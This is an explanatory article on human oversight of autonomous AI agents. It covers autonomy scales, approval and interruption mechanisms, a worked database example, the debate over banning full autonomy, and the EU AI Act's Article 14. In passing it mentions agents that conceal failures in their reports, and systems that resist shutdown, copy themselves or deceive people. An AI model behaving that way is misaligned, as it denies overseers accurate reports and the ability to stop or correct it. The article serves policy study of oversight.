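# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: what is recommended and what companies do

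## What it means for a person to oversee an AI agent

Human oversight of AI agents is the arrangements by which people monitor, approve, correct, override or stop AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. These agents write and run software, manage files, send messages and complete jobs that span several applications, and they can work for long stretches without anyone approving the individual steps. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and many governments and companies recommend it for agents more widely. In ordinary usage, the term covers very different situations, from a person reading and approving every action before it happens to a person who could find the log of an agent's past actions if someone asked.

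### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. This definition is close to the one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the company's Claude models. A tool call is one action that an agent takes through a tool, and researchers often measure an agent's activity by counting tool calls. To make a tool call, the agent's language model generates text that names an operation and gives the details, such as which record to delete, and ordinary software then carries out the operation.

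An agent makes tool calls in a loop. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the software passes the user's request to a language model, which generates either a tool call or a reply, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). The result of each tool call goes back to the model, which generates another call or a reply, until the task ends or something interrupts it.

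*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, uses "harness" for the software around the model that manages the agent's memory, passwords, cost limits and approval gates. The review treats an agent as a combination of model, harness, environment and the user or institution that delegates authority to it, because these parts vary independently. For example, a weak model can hold broad credentials. The harness is very important for oversight because it sits between the model's output and the world, so it can hold an action until a person answers. A permission prompt is the message that asks the user to allow or refuse one action. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required the user to approve each action by default, but users could choose to auto-approve actions instead.

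Chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products. If a chatbot supplies a faulty command for clearing disk space, someone has to run it before it does any damage, and that person may notice the fault, but an agent can run the command itself.

Errors also build on each other, because a wrong step changes the records that the agent reads at the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that agents' failures can do greater harm because people have fewer chances to intervene. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that less oversight leaves an agent more room to misread what its user wants. In *AI Agents Push Humans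 Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by checking outputs alone. An agent may delete files silently, and its report may conceal a failure.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They regard it as a choice developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

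Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. They compare the levels by following one request through all five, in which a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The last column of the table adds two common terms. A human is "in the loop" when the agent cannot take a given step until a person approves it, and "on the loop" when the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

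| Level and user's role | How the research request proceeds | What the user can do | Human in or on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | Control the whole workflow; the agent acts only on request or with approval | In the loop throughout |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent edit a plan and divide the tasks | Change the plan, or take over the agent's share at any time | In the loop for the plan, on the loop while the agent does its share |
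| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for preferences and expert advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without any means of taking over | In the loop when consulted, otherwise on the loop |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, then allow or refuse them | In the loop for those actions; between them, on the loop or absent |
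| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a full report with no further input | Read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | On the loop if someone is watching; otherwise no human |

The levels correspond only loosely to "in the loop" and "on the loop" because they describe what a design permits, while those terms describe what a person is actually doing. A level 5 agent, for example, has a human on the loop only while someone is observing it. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so the approver of a level 4 agent may not be a person. One product can also occupy several levels. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" modes at levels 3 to 5, sometimes within the same application.

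According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), scales of this kind began with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. The same framework holds that higher autonomy requires more rigorous controls, which is reasonable if other things are equal, but they seldom are. Zhu and Cai object that a single scale hides what an agent has permission to change, how long its task lasts and how hard its effects are to reverse. A level is useful for describing the user's role but is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. The unsupervised calculator is at level 5 and can do little damage, whereas a level 3 agent with access to a company's bank account can do a lot.

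### Four powers under one name

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. This definition combines four powers that a person can hold separately: approving an action beforehand, watching the work, stopping it, and reviewing it afterwards.

Approval comes before a tool call takes effect. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes an approval step that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes accordingly. A fixed rule can trigger the pause, as can the agent when it is uncertain, or coordinating software that detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Each of these triggers misses different cases. A fixed rule misses whatever its author did not foresee, for instance, and an agent will not ask about a mistake it has not recognised.

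To watch an agent, a person must be able to follow its work. The companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as legibility, which means that people can understand an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. It distinguishes legibility from auditability, which means that people can reconstruct what the agent did. A log of ten thousand lines may be fully auditable but too long for a person watching the agent to understand in time to intervene.

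In the companion report, interruptibility includes pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing an agent's actions, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. However, a person who can stop an agent may not be able to reverse what it has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail where an agent takes consequential and irreversible actions. For example, stopping an agent does not take back an email that a customer has already received.

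Review afterwards can correct reversible mistakes, establish what went wrong and prevent a repeat. It cannot prevent the harm already done.

People also do a good deal of oversight before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, identifies four forms of oversight work: setting instructions and limits, planning the task jointly with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing the results. The first two happen before the agent begins. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a philosophical case for treating advance limits as a mode of oversight in their own right. It argues that constant intervention in single actions destroys the autonomy that makes an agent useful, while intervention based on overall patterns comes too late for harms that become visible only after the fact. Advance limits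 reduce what can go wrong, but they leave nobody in charge of what the agent does within them, so they are better seen as a complement to the four powers than as a substitute.

### When supervision is meaningful

A person can formally hold some of these powers and still make no difference. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and name four conditions a person must meet to do that. The first is causal power, which a person lacks if they can only observe or if their stop button does not work. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. The third is self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. Approval fatigue (attention fades over many prompts) and automation bias (people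 accept a machine's wrong suggestion) make this harder. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means the person must actually want to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective exactly when that person is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. If they are right, a company that wants a responsible overseer must give that person the necessary knowledge and power as well as formally assigning the role.

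These conditions yield a practical test for agents. Supervision is meaningful when a person has the information, time, skill and power to change what the agent does before harm occurs. Information means seeing the action and its likely effects, and skill means being able to tell a good action from a bad one. Sterz and colleagues do not list time as a separate condition, but it is worth separating because agents act quickly. Someone who understands a mistaken deletion one second after it happens has the information, the skill and a working stop button, but is too late to prevent it.

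Three parties could hold the four powers: the developer that builds the model or agent, the deployer that puts it to work, and the user who gives it tasks.

- **Approving** usually falls to the user, though a deployer can assign it to a colleague with more expertise. The developer has to build the pause into the product, and the deployer decides which actions trigger it.
- **Watching** suits the user or the deployer's staff. A model developer often sees too little: Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers' software into a single agent session.
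- **Stopping** is open to all three in principle. The user can interrupt, the deployer can withdraw the agent's passwords, and the developer can cut off access to the model. Reversing the effects is a job for whoever controls the environment in which the agent acted.
- **Reviewing** depends on logs that the developer designs and the deployer configures and protects. Either of them, or the user, can then read them.

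Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but that in practice it falls almost entirely on users, who lack the mechanisms to do it. For example, if the developer built no way to pause the agent, even a diligent user cannot pause it.

### An invented example: 120 tool calls

In an invented example, a furniture shop asks an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent makes 120 tool calls. Of these, 75 calls read records and 42 make bulk edits that can be undone using the database's change log. Nothing can undo the other three. Call 60 sends customers an email summarizing their updated details, call 95 permanently deletes 310 records as duplicates, and call 118 instructs the payment company to erase the card details attached to those records.

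Early in the job, the agent wrongly decides that two records with the same phone number belong to the same person. Couples and flatmates share phones, so 90 of the 310 "duplicates" are separate customers. The agent first makes an edit based on this rule at call 31. Each call takes two seconds, and the whole job takes four minutes if nobody interrupts it.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person can still prevent |
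|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Each call and its details, before it runs | Everything, including the first bad merge at call 31 |
| Approval of the three only | Three requests, before they run | The email, the deletion and the card erasure; the bad merges have happened, but the change log can undo them |
| Live watching | Each call as it runs | Whatever has not yet run, with 58 seconds between the first bad merge and the email |
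| Review afterwards | The log and the tidied database | Only a repeat; the 42 edits are reversible, the other three calls are not |
| No oversight | Nothing, until a customer complains | Nothing in this run |

A person who approves every step has the most power over the agent, but perhaps under the worst conditions for using it. At twenty seconds a prompt, the 120 prompts add forty minutes to a four-minute job. Call 31 would merge two different people into one record, but the request looks harmless because they share a surname and phone number. Zhu and Cai warn that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds.

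With only three prompts, a person at the shop can spend several minutes on each, but how much that helps depends largely on what the prompts contain. "Delete 310 duplicates?" gives the person no way to check whether the records are duplicates. A random sample of twenty of those records, each beside the record the agent matched it to, would include about six wrong matches, which the person could spot from differences such as the names Anna and Peter. Someone must also have marked the right three calls in advance, and Feng and colleagues caution that it may be difficult to identify consequential actions reliably. If the shop has classed customer emails as routine, the agent makes call 60 without a prompt and sends some customers a summary of another person's orders.

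The live watcher has under a minute to notice the bad merge, understand it and press stop before that email is sent. Anyone who first looks at call 60 can see what happened but can no longer change it, which Zhu and Cai call notification rather than control. Anthropic maintains that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. That is right for the 42 edits, which can be corrected later. For the three irreversible calls, the person who receives a prompt is in a position to intervene, but the watcher barely has time to and the reviewer sees the calls too late.

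The shop can reduce the number of irreversible calls. It could replace permanent deletion with a thirty-day hold and keep outgoing email in a queue overnight. Someone who read the log the next morning could then restore the 90 customers and cancel the messages. The card details are in another company's system and would still be permanently deleted, so a person would need to approve call 118 before the agent made it.

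## The arguments for and against requiring a human

People who want a human in charge of AI agents may want any of three rules, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for the others. A ban on full autonomy would stop developers from building certain agents. An approval rule would let agents run but require a person to approve listed actions first, such as deleting records or moving money. An intervention rule would require only that a person can follow the agent's work and stop or change it in time. The three rules would affect the furniture shop's agent and an agent that writes software very differently.

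| Rule | The furniture shop's database agent | A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on full autonomy | Probably unaffected, because the agent uses only operations that its developer supplied | Legal or illegal, depending on how the ban defines full autonomy |
| Approval of listed actions | The email, the deletion and the card erasure wait for a person, if someone listed them | Changing a live system waits; drafting and testing do not |
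| Ability to intervene | No call has to wait, but 58 seconds is probably too short to catch the bad merge, so the shop would have to slow the agent or delay its emails | Someone must be able to halt the work before faulty code reaches customers |

### What counts as fully autonomous

The most direct case for a ban comes from four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. (Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2026 paper on oversight discussed above.)

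Their scale has five levels, ranked by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program, and at the third it chooses a function and its inputs. At the fourth, it also decides what to do next and when to stop, but developers have written every function it can use. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and the researchers say that the system is in control.

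This scale measures what an agent can execute, whereas the five levels of Feng and colleagues describe the user's role. An agent's level on one therefore doesn't determine its level on the other. An agent that writes scripts is at the top of the Hugging Face scale even if its user approves every command. The shop's agent uses ready-made database functions, so it stays at the fourth level even if nobody watches it.

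The definition is also ambiguous. In the table of levels, creating and running new code is enough for full autonomy, and ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do that routinely. The text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which could exempt a coding agent confined to one folder with no internet access. A ban based on the table would outlaw one of the most widely used kinds of agent, while one based on the narrower reading of the text would cover only agents that can escape the limits their developers set, which hardly any company claims to want.

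Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, use a different test in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They call AI fully autonomous when it can develop its own objectives and no responsible human oversees it. A coding agent that fixes a bug on request does not qualify, however much code it writes. The test is hard to apply because an agent told to "increase sales" must choose many intermediate goals, and an outsider can hardly tell when one of them has become a new objective. Since the definition already includes a lack of oversight, opposing full autonomy in this sense comes close to demanding oversight. Adewumi and colleagues more or less accept this, saying they do not object to autonomous AI as such.

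### The argument, premise by premise

The Hugging Face argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk to people grows with the control they cede to an agent.
2. Some of the resulting harms cannot be undone.
3. Testing cannot list every way in which an agent may fail.
4. So people must keep some control.

Mitchell and colleagues state the first premise and the conclusion outright. The second and third premises are reconstructed from their remarks on safety and security.

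To support the first premise, they gathered statements about agents' benefits and harms from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They judged that more autonomy increases risk without a matching benefit for nine of the values, and increases both risk and benefit for the other five, including efficiency and equity. They did not count incidents or measure harm, so their classification does not show how often agents cause damage.

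The premise is plausible if everything else stays equal, but risk also depends on what an agent can access. In one of the paper's own examples, an agent connected to someone's bank account could drain it. The agent would not need to write any code to do so, because the danger comes from its access. Zhu and Cai object that single scales of autonomy leave this out. The premise also omits the risks of having a person do the job. Mitchell and colleagues grant that people treat others inconsistently when they are hungry or tired, and that robots could spare people from defusing bombs. Where a person does a job worse than the machine, taking back control adds risk.

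The second premise is true, because some harm can't be undone. The gravest cases in the paper are deaths, for example if a surgical robot or a missile system bypasses its safeguards, and leaking a secret is also irreversible. But only three of the shop agent's tool calls were irreversible, which favours requiring approval for particular actions over a ban. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient's treatment is waiting for a signature.

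The researchers support the third premise by pointing out that individually safe operations can combine in harmful ways, and that an agent writing its own code can open security holes its developers never foresaw. The number of possible combinations supports their argument. An agent that has 20 tools and takes 10 steps can follow 20^10 different sequences, or about ten trillion, not counting the different inputs to each tool. This is true even if the agent writes no code, so the problem starts below the level that the researchers want to ban.

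*Regulating AI Agents* describes two trials in which an AI agent's success in one office was a poor guide to its performance in another. In the first, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office, and the business lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

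Still, a test can be useful even if it doesn't find every failure. Regulators approve medicines based on estimated rates of side effects, and developers could estimate an agent's failure rate in the same way. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the test tasks resemble the real ones, and the vending machine example suggests that a close resemblance is hard to achieve.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a person will catch what the tests missed. The paper's evidence is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. Those people had a second source of information, which a user who sees only an agent's own description of what it is about to do does not have. The case is therefore better evidence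 for well-equipped supervisors than for human approval in general.

Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations are milder than their paper's title. They want reliable ways to override agents, clear boundaries on what agents may do, and methods to verify that agents stay within them. None of this requires a person to approve each step. They also say they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. If their definition is read broadly, that judgement now looks wrong, because Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). A defender of the paper could reply that such agents work within limits and so are not fully autonomous, but the paper's proposed ban would then cover much less.

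The researchers briefly consider the opposing view that powerful AI could offset human error and help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should still always keep some control. This restates their conclusion without addressing whether the person in control would prevent more errors than they cause.

### Accountability and democratic control

An agent cannot pay damages or go to prison, so when it harms someone, a person or a company has to answer for it. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a "many hands" problem, in which one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each may know too little about the others' part to prevent the harm. If Sterz and colleagues are right that responsibility requires knowledge and power, naming a human supervisor solves this problem only when the supervisor has both. A supervisor with neither,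 such as an employee who clicked through 120 prompts in forty minutes, would take the blame for a harmful call without being responsible for it.

Lawmakers can also hold companies accountable without requiring a person in the loop, by making them liable for what their agents do. Liability comes after the harm and helps only if the victim can show what happened and the company can pay. But it gives companies a reason to find out which of their agents' actions need a supervisor.

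The argument from democratic control applies even if AI makes no mistakes. An AI system might run a city's budget better than the council does, but residents could not vote it out. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the question to old arguments about autocracy. In his view, even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

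The argument from democratic control stays equally strong as AI improves, while the argument from safety weakens as AI becomes more reliable. But democratic control applies mainly to exercises of public power, such as deciding who receives housing benefit, where the people affected have a claim to a say. It gives little reason to put a person in charge of most of what agents do, such as merging duplicate records in a shop's database.

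### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the broadest public demand for human control so far. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute, a coalition of faith groups, unions, campaigners and AI researchers wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, launched it on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles, and those under "Keeping Humans in Charge" bear most directly on agents:

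- **Control.** People should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. They should have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide, forbid and override it.
- **Shutdown.** Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly. Developers must not design systems that can resist shutdown, copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or control weapons of mass destruction.
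- **Independent oversight.** Where a highly autonomous system is not obviously controllable, outsiders with real power to prohibit it must review it before development starts. Self-regulation by the industry does not count.
- **Superintelligence.** Nobody should develop it until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

The signatories mostly call for people to be able to intervene, and for a ban on some designs. They do not ask for a person to approve individual actions. The word "capacity" is the most demanding part of the text, because a stop button would not satisfy it if the person holding it could not understand what the agent was doing. However, the signatories do not define "powerful", "highly autonomous" or "promptly".

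By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were among the first organisations to support it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main US union federation, endorsed the spirit of the principles but published its own statement. The institute wants workers to help decide when and how AI is deployed, and warns against conceding that adoption is inevitable.

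The people on the list support human control but agree on little else. Their support is broad partly because of the wording, since it is easier to agree that an off-switch should exist than to agree on who checks it and what happens to a company without one.

The campaign also cites public opinion. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The second option combined speed with weak regulation, and the sponsor was promoting the principles at the time. The poll is decent evidence that voters like the idea of human control, but it does not measure how much delay or expense they would accept for it.

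### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would make part of this programme law and go beyond it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

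The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A further ban would cover systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes past statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

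The bill regulates how capable AI systems can be, although people sometimes cite it as a demand for human oversight of agents. It would ban a model that matched people across many tasks even if ten people supervised its every action, but a weak agent with a company's passwords could remain legal without any supervision. The bill does require the government to oversee developers. The new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their lifetimes and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. A rival proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals more directly with the everyday use of agents. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can deploy agents safely.

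The bill's main weakness is its broad definitions. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The objection has merit because "match or exceed" human performance over "a broad range" of tasks is a far lower bar than superintelligence in its usual sense of AI well beyond human ability. Some critics share the sponsors' worries. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a pause of some years may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by a single country. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

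### Anthropic's case against fixed forms of oversight

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants rules to focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. It based this on usage records showing that experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted their agents more often.

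The argument is strong. A rule that prescribes approvals regulates whether the supervisor clicks a button, which is weak evidence that anyone looked at the action. It also spreads attention evenly over actions with very different risks, as the shop's 120 prompts would. And it would write into law a method that suits today's products, so companies would still have to collect approvals even if a better method of supervision appeared, such as a clear summary of an agent's plan before it starts.

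Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells coding agents and the models behind many others, and customers get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. It would also bear much of the cost of complying with a stricter rule. This interest is a reason to check the claim about safety against evidence from other sources, though the claim may still be true.

The larger problem with Anthropic's standard is that it is hard to enforce. An inspector can tell from a log whether an agent asked for approval, but not whether a distracted employee could have stopped the agent in time. A company could declare that its staff are in a position to intervene without ever finding out whether that is true. Regulators could make the standard testable, for example by planting a harmful action in a trial run and timing how long the supervisor takes to stop it. Without such a test,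 an intervention rule is easier to satisfy on paper than an approval rule.

The two rules also overlap more than the debate suggests, because an intervention rule taken seriously would require approval for some actions, such as the shop's card erasure. The remaining dispute is over who decides which actions need approval. Lawmakers would write a list that everyone can check, but it would quickly go out of date. A deployer knows its own systems much better but has a reason to keep the list short.

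### Cost and speed

If supervising an agent takes too much of people's time, the agent is no longer worth using, and important benefits may be lost. In his reply to Axios, discussed below, Amodei said that more automation could bring economic gains and, in some applications, save lives.

Reviewing an action is worth the cost, on average, when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *q* is the probability that a reviewer catches the mistake if there is one, *L* is the loss the mistake would cause, and *c* is the cost of the review.

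If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends 20 seconds on a prompt, *c* is about 33 cents. If one action in fifty is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, reviewing an edit that would cost $5 to fix if wrong saves 5 cents on average, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a deletion that would cost $10,000 if wrong saves $100 on average, so even a five-minute review, at $5, would be worth the money. With these invented but reasonable numbers, the cost argument holds against requiring approval for every step, but not against requiring it for a few dangerous actions.

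The reviewer's chance of catching a mistake is the weak point in this calculation. If a long run of trivial prompts leaves the reviewer catching only one bad deletion in a hundred, the expected saving from reviewing the deletion falls from $100 to $2. Unnecessary prompts therefore take up the reviewer's time and also make the necessary prompts less valuable.

Supporters of oversight add that unsupervised errors are expensive too. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's mistakes can cascade in complex ways that are slow, difficult and stressful to untangle, and companies easily leave this out when they calculate an agent's savings. Supporters also argue that a company does not bear all the losses from its agent's errors. The shop saves on the reviewer's wages, but its 90 deleted customers bear part of the loss. A company that counts only its own losses will supervise too little, which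 is a standard reason for having a law.

One argument against requiring a human is that agents act too fast for people to review everything they do. An agent can take thousands of actions while a person reads a page. *Regulating AI Agents* makes a related legal argument, that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act fit poorly with systems meant to run largely without people. But a supervisor doesn't have to keep pace with the whole job if the agent stops for approval only before irreversible steps. Companies can also have an automated reviewer check the other steps, although a person then needs grounds to trust that reviewer.

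The second version is more serious. If an agent's work becomes too complex for its supervisor to judge, a pause gives the supervisor more time but doesn't help them understand the work. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Checking work is often easier than doing it, as when a programmer runs tests on code that would have taken a week to write. This helps less when nobody can say in advance what a correct result looks like, as with a business strategy or the design of a new AI system.

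Some people conclude from this that human review is becoming a formality and should give way to automated checks, while others conclude that nobody should delegate work that nobody can supervise. The declaration's signatories take the second view of highly autonomous systems. Amodei takes a similar view of AI research, arguing that if AI builds its successors too autonomously, their abilities could grow faster than people can control.

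The case for requiring a human depends heavily on whether countries and companies can slow down without falling behind competitors. Sanders and Casar have faced the objection that a mandatory American pause makes no sense without an international agreement, and Roll Call quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A country or company that believes this will see each hour of human review as an hour lost to a competitor. This belief is weakest for routine business agents, because a company that holds its agents' deletions overnight loses very little to its competitors.

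### The November 2026 dispute over superintelligent AI

The most public argument about handing decisions to AI concerned superintelligent systems, which do not exist yet. On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), on the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also included public remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

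Competitors had already distanced themselves from the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" but said his view was "mixed" on letting AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products, and Suleyman agreed with him on that point. Axios stood by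 its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The two camps hardly differ on governance. That same month, Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", using Amodei's exact words. By 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

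The hard cases fall on both sides of Amodei's distinction. An agent that decides which patient gets the last intensive-care bed is completing a task but also exercising power over people who never agreed to it. His remark about life-critical cases suggests handing the decision to AI once it decides better than people do, but his insistence on democratic legitimacy suggests that people should at least set the criteria and be able to overrule the result. A hospital could do both, but only if someone designs the arrangement that way.

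Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that much of the industry has stopped asking whether handing control to machines is desirable. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not OpenAI's, develops a Harvard lecture in which he urged his audience to reject the assumption that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026), he said that people in the industry share this assumption because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. If he is right, part of the case for handing over control is only a prediction, which gives nobody a reason to help bring the outcome about.

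The best argument for handing over control is the comparison with self-driving cars, which Mills attributes to its proponents. They say that once statistics show the car is safer than the driver, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all. This applies to ordinary agents as much as to superintelligence, and it is persuasive for a narrow task with a good record. But a car does only one job, its crashes are hard to miss, and its makers can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. An office agent does hundreds of different jobs, nobody has a comparable error rate for the people it replaces, and some of its mistakes, like the shop's 90 missing customers, are discovered only when someone complains.

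## What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the most detailed legal duty to keep people in charge of AI systems. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article mainly requires that people be able to intervene, and with one exception it does not require anyone to approve an action before it happens. Nobody has to comply with it until December 2027, and even then it may not cover many coding and office agents.

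### The developer's duties under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text dated 27 July 2026) requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the developer could reasonably foresee. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer (the Act's "provider") can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

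The developer must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things. Suppose a company uses an agent to read 400 job applications, rank them, and email rejections to the 300 lowest-scoring applicants.

The recruiter in charge must be able to understand what the agent can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Reading one application at a time would not be enough, because a pattern such as rejecting nearly everyone who took a career break shows up only in a summary of many decisions.

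The recruiter must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five duties because people can know about a bias and still have it, and a developer might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. The duty applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. If an agent sends the rejections itself, the recruiter has no recommendation to accept too readily, but may still trust the agent's progress reports too much.

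The recruiter must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent scores an applicant 62 out of 100, the recruiter needs to know whether the score estimates future performance or similarity to people the company hired before.

The recruiter must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is simple when the output is a ranking, but reversing a rejection email means writing again to an applicant who may already have taken another job.

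Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". If the recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 150 rejections, the records should at least show which applicants received them.

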